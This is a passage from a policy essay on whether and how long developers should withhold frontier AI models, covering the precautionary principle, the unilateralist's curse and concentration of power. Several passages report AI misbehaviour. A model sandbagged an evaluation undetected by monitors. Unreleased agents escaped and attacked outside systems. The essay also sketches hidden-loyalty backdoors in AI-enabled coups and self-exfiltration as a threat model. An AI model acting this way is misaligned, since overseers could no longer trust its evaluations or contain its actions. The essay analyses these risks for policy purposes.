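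The 43.6% figure depends on the range Commey chose for each value, so it isn't the probability that developers should publish their weights. Commey spread the 2,048 combinations evenly across those ranges, without any evidence that the real values are equally likely to lie anywhere in them. With narrower ranges, controlled access won 7.7% of the time. With wider ones, it won 32.3% of the time, almost level with the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights.

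Controlled access won in only 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest. It also did better when attackers were slow to find substitutes. It did worse as the benefits of wide access grew, winning 31.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of that range and 6.5% in the highest. Two people could therefore accept all of Commey's mathematics and agree about attackers, but still disagree about a release because they disagree about how much ordinary users would gain from it.

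### How far behind the open models are

Open models are the easiest substitute to observe. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM 5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier, around March or April, when Glasswing began. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a slightly shorter lag in July, after measuring one of six to ten months in 2025.

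If attackers took 6.5 months on average to find a substitute, s would be about 1.85. At Commey's baseline deployment rate, a one-year window would then have a 0.57 probability of success instead of 0.70. But a lag between models is only a rough guide to s. A state might steal the weights in the first week, and a small gang might need months to get an open model working after its release. Two models with equal test scores may also differ in how well they can break into a real network.

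An open model also becomes available to everyone on the same day, giving a hospital the same access as a criminal. Commey's mathematics omits this by assuming that attackers and defenders search independently. The benefit of the earlier restriction is the time before the open release and any repairs people made in that time.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. By 27 August it had joined OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In late October so many critical flaws became public at once that people spoke of "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise,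 though he also thinks the heavy load on emergency teams looks like "the system working".

### Keeping a discovery secret

Security researchers have long faced a smaller version of this problem. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch is available, whichever comes first. The delay gives the maker time to write a fix and users time to install it. The deadline matters just as much, because a company that could keep its flaws secret forever would have less reason to fix them.

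On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a small patch can't fix them. People have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies had planned to finish their own replacement several years from now, but will now finish in the first half of 2027.

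Keeping this secret is easier to justify than restricting Mythos. Most people have no use for a way to break encryption, so they lose very little by not knowing it, whereas withholding a general model also deprives them of its help with everything else. The companies could also publish the remedy without revealing the flaw, since a bank can start replacing its cryptography today without learning how anyone would attack the old kind.

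Anthropic seems to follow a consistent rule of publishing findings that would help researchers without endangering anyone, and withholding those that might help people attack systems in use. In July it had published in detail two other advances against cryptographic methods, one of which seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither advance affected any system in use.

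Secrecy does have drawbacks here. Outside cryptographers can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and a small company has to decide how much to spend on an urgent replacement without knowing whether its systems are at risk. If the weaknesses affect encryption, some damage may also be irreversible, because a spy who recorded messages years ago could decrypt them later whatever their owners do now. The announcement also includes no date for publishing the findings, unlike the 90-day convention.

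Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) a day earlier, after the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. She supports care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research that produces them. She argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in wider use of cryptography, but her argument does not depend on that.

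The companies quote Goldwasser with approval, and their secrecy about the findings is compatible with her view. But they are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and this may conflict with her view. A professor testing a cipher and a criminal trying to break it would make much the same request, so a broad filter would slow the research she wants to protect. Giving vetted cryptographers access, as security teams already have, would avoid most of this conflict.

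### When a delay is justified, and when it should end

Delaying a model's general release is worthwhile when defenders have a specific use for the time, can act before attackers find another route, and protect many people if they succeed. Glasswing met these conditions fairly well in April. Its partners maintained software that billions of people use, and open models were months behind. The same case is harder to make for a model that helps people make biological weapons. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch, so a two-month delay would achieve little unless the developer could name something that would be ready by the end of it.

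Delaying a release has some value even if defenders fix nothing in the meantime, because it postpones attacks. But the same reason could be used to justify another delay every year. Anyone who relies on it is defending a permanent restriction and should say so, because users would then lose much more than a few months of access.

Waiting until defenders have fixed everything would also make a delay permanent as long as Anthropic's open-source record grows by thousands of findings every month. A better approach is to compare what each additional month of delay would achieve with what it would cost. Suppose withholding a model costs its would-be users $30 million a month. Defenders fix the worst flaws first, so their work reduces the expected damage from attacks by $80 million in the first month, $40 million in the second and $20 million in the third. A three-month delay would prevent $140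 million of expected damage at a cost of $90 million, but the developer should release the model after two months because the third would cost $10 million more than it saved.

Real developers don't have such figures, but they can measure some of what the figures depend on. Commey recommends tying a window to tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the patches. He also recommends reviewing the window when a new foreign model appears or promised repairs fail to arrive. A developer could also set an end date at the start, as the 90-day convention does, and extend the window only if it publishes evidence that repairs are still reaching users quickly enough to justify the wait.

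A delay should end early if attackers get an adequate substitute, since it would then mostly hold back people who obey the rules. It should also shrink as soon as a filter can separate the dangerous requests from the rest, as Anthropic's filter did in June. The head-start argument for restricting what Mythos could do in April is much weaker now that anyone can download a model that turns Firefox patches into attacks for $1,000. Anthropic can still make that argument for anything Mythos 5.2 can do that GLM 5.3 can't, but only if it can say which repairs the extra time is for.

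## Precaution when the dangers are uncertain

Deciding whether vetting or a delay is worthwhile requires at least a rough estimate of the harm it would prevent. There may be no such estimate for a new frontier model, because the developer may not know how likely an attack is or even what kinds of attack the model makes possible. The argument from precaution is that a developer or a government should sometimes hold a model back before anyone has shown that it would do harm.

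The idea comes mostly from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while there was no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what anyone must do. A government that accepted it could not reject a safety rule merely because nobody had yet used a model to make a virus. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar reading,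 in which precaution justifies restrictive rules without requiring them.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle make precaution a duty. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote the Wingspread statement, which says that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that whoever wants to carry on the activity must bear the burden of proof. This reverses the presumption of access. Brooks would restrict open models only as a last resort and wants regulators to prove the danger, whereas a follower of Wingspread would want the developer to prove safety.

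The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a version for catastrophes only, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). It uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. Suppose one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, because 6 is better than 5, although the second could pay more than twice as much. Gardiner therefore draws on criteria from John Rawls, adds a requirement that the threats be realistic, and would apply maximin only when all four of these conditions hold:

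1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or people can only guess at them.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that nobody could accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

A model that might help a biology graduate design a pandemic virus could meet most of these conditions. The outcome would be unacceptable, its probability is hard to estimate, and the threat is realistic if experts can describe how the graduate would get from the model's answers to a working virus. The second condition is the hardest to meet, since people care a great deal about what a frontier model could do for medicine or their own work. But hardly anyone needs its help making viruses more transmissible. Gardiner's principle therefore supports filtering a few subjects much more strongly than withholding the whole model.

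*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by precaution, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture it better. It also denies that such practices form a scale from weak to strong. A captain in fog, for example, may slow down, post a lookout or sound the horn, and it would be odd to ask which is strongest. Withholding a model is likewise only one of several precautions an AI developer can take.

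### The dangers of holding back

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks and so they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Requiring years of testing for new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make water companies close, and their customers may then dig wells that contain even more arsenic.

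Withholding a frontier model can also cause harm. Engineers might have used it to find a flaw in hospital software before a criminal did, or biologists might have found a treatment sooner. If the treatment would save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month delay would lead to 3,000 deaths. A strong precautionary principle would forbid the delay as well as the release.

Sunstein believes that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A power cut caused by an AI-written cyberattack would be widely reported, but deaths caused by a drug arriving a year late would be much harder to notice.

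This objection defeats a rule that forbids any activity with an unproven risk. It is weaker against Gardiner's version, because maximin can help only if some option has an acceptable worst case. If both releasing and withholding a model could end in catastrophe, maximin does not apply and people need another way to decide. The two dangers are often unequal. A four-week delay loses about four weeks of the model's benefits, which may be a great deal, but a pandemic could do far more harm. Sunstein could fairly reply that anyone who makes this comparison is already weighing costs and benefits.

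He accepts the weak versions, which he calls a truism, and thinks the useful task is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The European Commission adopted a similar approach in 2000, when it said precautionary measures should be proportionate and based on a study of the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting.

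### Releases that nobody can undo

A more specific argument for waiting depends on the difference between mistakes that people can correct and mistakes that they can't.

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. A developer that waits can still publish later.
3. Waiting is likely to show whether the model is dangerous.
4. People lose less by waiting than they risk losing through an immediate release.
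5. So the developer should wait.

Suppose there are two periods, and a model has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model is worth 10 to its users in each period, or 20 in all. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model leads to a loss of 200. If the developer waits for one period, it learns which kind of model it has and publishes only a safe one. It could instead offer hosted access immediately and withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous, after a loss of 50.

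| Policy | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | −200 | −2 |
| Wait one period, then publish if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Offer hosted access now, withdraw if dangerous | 20 | −50 | 13 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing the weights now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, so waiting, at 9, is much better, even though the model is probably safe. Hosted access is better still, at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. Waiting would be better than hosted access only if the loss before withdrawal exceeded 90, because 18 − 0.1 × 90 = 9. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument against publishing weights early, but a much weaker one against hosted access.

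The potential harm from hosted access depends on what happens before the provider notices the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the company's safety policy, treats misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. That seems right for many cyberattacks. But a person who has obtained the design of a virus still has it after the provider withdraws the model, so the first serious misuse might also be the worst. If the loss before withdrawal were 200, hosted access would be worth −2, the same as publishing the weights.

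Waiting is also only worthwhile if the developer learns something from it. If the developer learned nothing, publishing the weights one period late would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and it would be better never to release the model. If tests catch 80% of dangerous models and pass every safe one, waiting is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 = 5. Its value is negative if they catch fewer than 55%. Some dangers may appear only when millions of people use a model, and a developer can't discover those in the laboratory.

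A follower of maximin would ignore the 90% and look only at the worst outcomes. This rules out hosted access, which could lose 50. But waiting and never releasing both have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin gives no reason to prefer a short delay to a permanent ban. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. If the model is safe, waiting gains 10 where hosted access would have gained 20, a regret of 10, while never releasing it has a regret of 20. The greatest possible regret is 50 for hosted access and 200 for publishing the weights, so someone who wants to minimise the greatest regret would choose the short delay.

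A developer can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends paying more attention to worse scenarios even when people can assign precise probabilities to them. Someone who counted the 10% danger as if it were 20% would value hosted access at 6 and waiting at 8, so they would wait. Two developers could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still choose differently, because one is more averse to disaster.

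### The unilateralist's curse

The example has only one developer, but in practice several may have similar models, and one open release is enough to give everyone access. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how this can go wrong even if all the developers want what is best for the world. Each judges the value of a release separately and makes some error, so the developer that releases its model will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

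Suppose five developers could each publish a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers it would be 65%. This assumes their errors are independent. Real developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they may tend to make the same mistakes, which would bring the figure for five developers closer to 10%.

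Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. The developers could share their evidence, or each could require a larger expected benefit before releasing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent who is one of four should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. The developers could also vote. If a release needed three votes out of five, the chance of wrongly publishing the dangerous model would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

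In 1974 American microbiologists set a precedent for collective restraint by agreeing to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

One developer's restraint achieves much less. If one of the five promises never to publish and the others carry on as before, the chance of a release falls only from 41% to 34%. Anthropic made a related point in February 2026, when it weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.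 That could be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if all five act on it, nobody pauses and the chance of a release stays at 41%.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy discussed in the critical post, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, because without them every company could use one developer's mistake to justify weakening its own safeguards.

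The curse also works in reverse when any one of several parties can block a good decision. Suppose a safe model needs approval from its developer, a cloud company and a government, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks it is 27%. Adding checks therefore reduces the risk of a bad release but increases the risk of a bad restriction.

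*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the whole approach. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that older societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons. Ellsberg's leak is also a poor guide to a release that could start a pandemic, because the benefits of unilateral action in most cases are weak evidence about the few cases where a mistake would be catastrophic.

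### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI has acted on a danger before confirming it. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

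The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The company tightened its security rules and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models, after the July break-in at Hugging Face and the worries about Astra. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Precaution was a burden even for work that continued, since monitoring the models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work itself.

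On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In one test by experts, the model built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. It planned to give more defenders, beyond the first testers, access to the advanced cyber abilities through its Daybreak Blue programme.

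The August decision is a good example of reasonable precaution. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent another 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker security. It also had reason to hold back whatever its competitors did, because Astra might have attacked outside systems by itself from inside OpenAI's laboratory, as other OpenAI agents had done in July, and only OpenAI could prevent that. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI risk campaign group Future of Life Institute, called for more than "a unilateral temporary pause". He is probably right about the industry as a whole, since Anthropic was saying at the time that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

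The release is harder to assess. Someone who followed a strong precautionary principle would have expected OpenAI to become more cautious once it had confirmed the danger. Instead, OpenAI treated the danger as established and asked whether its safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers that check requests and staff who investigate suspicious accounts, so the chance of getting past the whole system could be much lower.

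OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task started through the API would stop.

### When precaution should end

A restriction that lasts until someone proves a model safe will never end, because no amount of testing can prove that. Suppose experts make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. This would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about one in 1,000. After 30,000 failures, the limit would be about one in 10,000. Some risk always remains, and anyone who wants to keep the restriction can point to it.

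A threshold does not solve this if nobody can tell which side of it a model is on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this objection to rules for protecting any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. The objection applies equally to a rule against releasing any model with a significant probability of enabling a catastrophe. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, the rule provides no way to decide which estimate to use.

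OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to the critical post on the framework, this standard is hardly meaningful because a sufficient reduction in risk is by definition enough. A vague standard can prolong a restriction, but a company under commercial pressure can also use it to end one too soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to get developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them.

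Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a slowdown should give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than last for a fixed period. In the same article, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom expresses doubt. He expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for developers to verify that their models behave as intended.

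Verifying that a model is safe may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra obeyed security restrictions better than its predecessor but also had more control over the written reasoning that the company monitors. When testers told it to underperform on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Good results in ordinary tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and waiting might not produce better evidence unless researchers also find better tests.

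Restrictions can still shrink as the evidence improves. Anthropic made Fable 5's biology filter broad as a precaution. Less than three months after launch, the company said version 5.1 would intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, according to Axios. If the new filter is as safe as the old one, most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary, but Anthropic could not have known in June which ones.

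A developer that restricts a model as a precaution should therefore say at the start which tests it will run, what results would lead to a release, and what it will do if the results are unclear. The standard should depend on the kind of release. With the values in the two-period example, hosted access is better than waiting if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 17%, but publishing the weights immediately is better than waiting only if that chance is below about 5%. A developer that put the chance at 10% would have a good reason to keep the weights private for now, but not to withhold hosted access.

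## Keeping the strongest models inside a few institutions

A developer that holds back a model as a precaution usually keeps using it. Its engineers write code with it, and approved partners may too. If the model gives people great power, the restriction leaves that power with whoever imposed it, which may itself be dangerous.

### The argument from power

1. A frontier model gives great power to those who can use it fully.
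2. A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps it for its own staff and for people it chooses.
3. So withholding the model makes those people more powerful relative to everyone else.
4. A large difference in power is dangerous, even if the powerful currently mean well.
5. So this danger counts against the restriction, alongside whatever harm the restriction prevents.

The second premise is false if the developer deletes the model or stops running it. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because a restriction can have this drawback and still be worthwhile.

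Jeremy Howard made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, in response to proposals to license the development of frontier models. He expected insiders with the weights to build the next model faster than anyone limited to hosted access, because good models help researchers make better ones. He also expected people who wanted power to try to join the companies or the licensing agency, or to steal the weights. He feared that groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

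Howard argued that licences are unnecessary if AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful, because ordinary law can deal with misuse, and that if AI keeps improving, licences give a few companies control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument leaves out models between those extremes, which is roughly where Mythos was in April 2026. Such a model can help a gang break into hospital computer systems without helping its developer defy a government. Restricting it may prevent serious harm while shifting little political power.

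His point about faster research is harder to answer. Suppose two developers are level when one gets a model that speeds up its research by 50%. In a year it does 18 months' worth of work at the old pace. If the other never gets the model, it does 12 months' worth and falls another six months behind every year. If it gets the model after four months, it does 16 months' worth, ends the year two months behind, and then keeps pace. A delay therefore concentrates power much less than a permanent restriction, unless the leader has a better model by then and withholds that one too.

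Howard was mainly worried about what governments would do. By June 2026 a company had made a similar decision by itself, when Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* mentions another possible motive, gaining a big enough lead to be able to pause later, but argues that outsiders can't know the real one and that motive should matter less than who gets to decide. It calls the choice of who can use frontier models "a new form of power", but says no other arrangement is obviously better, since a government that forced companies to sell to their competitors would cause other problems.

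*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also responds to that episode. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, and he warns that "good intentions are not a governance system". He also says universities can hardly get access to the state-of-the-art systems that grew out of their own research. This is exaggerated if he means hosted access, because a university can buy access to Fable like anyone else, but it is true of the weights and of the computing power needed to train such a model.

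### What exclusive access could do for a coup

Most coups need many helpers. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine how AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

Some of the danger has little to do with restricted access. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, even if the public had equally good models. Another danger depends on a few people having abilities that nobody else has. It starts when AI becomes better than human experts at AI research, which lets the leading developer pull far ahead of its rivals. An executive or a government official then reserves the newest model for a small group, perhaps for security reasons. The group uses it to plan, persuade people and break into computer systems. The group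 might also take control of the army's automated weapons, or design new ones without employing engineers who could report the project.

Exclusivity matters here because defenders with an equally good model could find the weak points in the army's software first. It also worsens another danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A developer could train a system to obey a hidden master, sell it to the army and rely on it to pass the army's tests. The fewer outsiders can examine the model, the less likely anyone is to notice the hidden loyalty. Public access through a chat page would help only a little, since detecting it may require access to the weights.

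Nobody has attempted such a coup, and it would take much more than the ability to find flaws in browsers. The objection from power is also weak against Fable's biology filter and much stronger against its limits on building frontier models. Anthropic's managers gain almost no political power by keeping answers about virology from the public, but they could gain a great deal by being the only people with the best model for hacking, strategy or AI research.

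### The gap between internal and public models

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies might have strong reasons to keep their most advanced models internal for as long as they used them. Anthropic disclosed such a model, Model 2, in a risk report of 14 August 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that the improvement from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them.

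Model 2 is only modest evidence of a dangerous concentration of power. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in September and November, so an advantage of that size may not have lasted long. A greater worry is that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

By November the gap seemed larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The sources said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others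 wanted to stop training new models. There was also a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. But outsiders have seen some of what the unreleased models can do. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. The mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce it.

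OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it did not address its own use of a model before release. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. It accepts that internal use needs limits, although so far it mostly sets those limits itself.

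### What outsiders can no longer see

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors look for its faults. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside a company gets none of this outside scrutiny, so governments mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. Anthropic dropped the hidden limits on Fable 5 within days because customers protested, which they could not have done if they had never heard of the model.

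Outsiders also lose time to prepare. A bank's security team can try a released model on the bank's own software and see what attackers may soon be able to do. If the model is secret, the team must rely on the developer's description, if there is one. The team might first see the ability in an open model with no safeguards, though open models could take longer to catch up if their developers had no public model to learn from. Selected partners can give some of this warning, as Glasswing's did, but only if they know about the model.

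A company may also control a model less tightly in internal use than in public use. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a public chatbot can't do. Internal use affects the public later too, because a model that helps design its successor influences how that successor behaves and how soon it arrives.

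The law has been slow to cover AI systems that companies use internally. Kwon and Casper examined four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026. The EU's AI Act seems to apply to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those made solely for scientific research. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither state defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duty applies, or provides for independent checks of the summaries. A proposed federal law would have had no means of enforcement against systems that stayed inside a company. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

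Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice (an American law and policy institute), argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, quote Toh and apply the point to the summer's incidents, in which unreleased models attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States. Withholding the models from customers did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's testers left the agents unmonitored, with enough time and computing power to keep trying to escape until they succeeded.

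Howard argued in 2023 that developing a model could not be harmful, because a model can do no harm until somebody uses it. The summer's incidents show that the distinction between development and use matters little in practice, because developers have to use a model to test it, and the test itself can cause harm.

### Does "too dangerous to release" mean too dangerous to use?

If the danger comes from malicious users, a company can consistently say that a model is too dangerous to sell but safe enough for its staff. In the earlier example, 10 of a model's 10 million users were malicious. A developer with 5,000 employees and the same proportion of malicious people could expect 0.005 malicious employees. Even if a malicious employee were 20 times as dangerous as a malicious user, because the internal version has no filters, the danger would be equivalent to 0.1 malicious users, a hundredth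 of what a public release would bring.

The result is different if the danger is that the model will act against instructions. Suppose the public would run the company's agents for 100 million hours a year, with safeguards that allow one serious escape in that time. The company's own staff run them for only 10 million hours, but with fewer safeguards and more access, so they also expect one escape a year. Withholding the model from the public would reduce the expected total from two to one. The remaining escape may be the worse one, since it would happen close to the weights and the systems that train new models. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview lists, among other routes to harm, a model copying itself out of the company and a "persistent rogue internal deployment".

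"Internal" use can also extend beyond a company's employees to its contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Those 133 million chats were unfiltered, not necessarily dangerous. But a company that sends most of the public's biology requests to a weaker model should be able to explain why its contractors needed no filter.

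Many of the employees in Mills's report were worried about models that are hard to contain. Keeping those models for internal use doesn't address that worry well, and the colleagues who want to stop training are more consistent. The best argument for internal use is that researchers can't learn to control a model without running it. That justifies safety research in a well-guarded setting, but not letting the model write the company's code or help build its successor. A developer that does those things with a model it considers uncontrollable has to explain why the danger matters less when the developer itself benefits. Model 2 is not an example of this, because Anthropic never said it was withholding that model as too dangerous.

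### Whether release would spread the power

Publishing a model's weights would end the developer's exclusive access, but power might not spread very far, because people also need chips to run the model. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If a company can run 100,000 copies of an open model and a university can run 100, the company still has a thousand times as many agents working for it.

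Releasing a model can also benefit companies that are already powerful. A large company can download a small one's model, improve it and sell it to customers the small company could never reach. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that having many models may make power less concentrated, but notes that Nvidia has its own reasons to support openness. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains if many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

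*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection. If a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data secret, and only it has the computing power to train the model, other people can use that model but can't make the next one. They still depend on the developer's willingness to keep publishing, which can change quickly. Meta, for example, has suggested that it might close its most capable future models.

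These are good reasons not to expect too much from open weights, but they don't show that exclusive access is harmless. With 100 copies, a university can test the company's claims and look for hidden loyalties, which it couldn't do without any. Epoch AI also reports that the top laboratories don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so others would have plenty of chips to run the weights if the laboratories published them. The laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make publishing the weights a weaker remedy.

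The danger of misuse also matters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists competition and giving more people a say in how AI is governed among the benefits of open weights, but adds that these benefits don't settle whether a developer should publish a particular model. If a model could help a graduate student make a pandemic virus, publishing it to limit its developer's influence would be reckless.

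### Oversight and wider access for institutions

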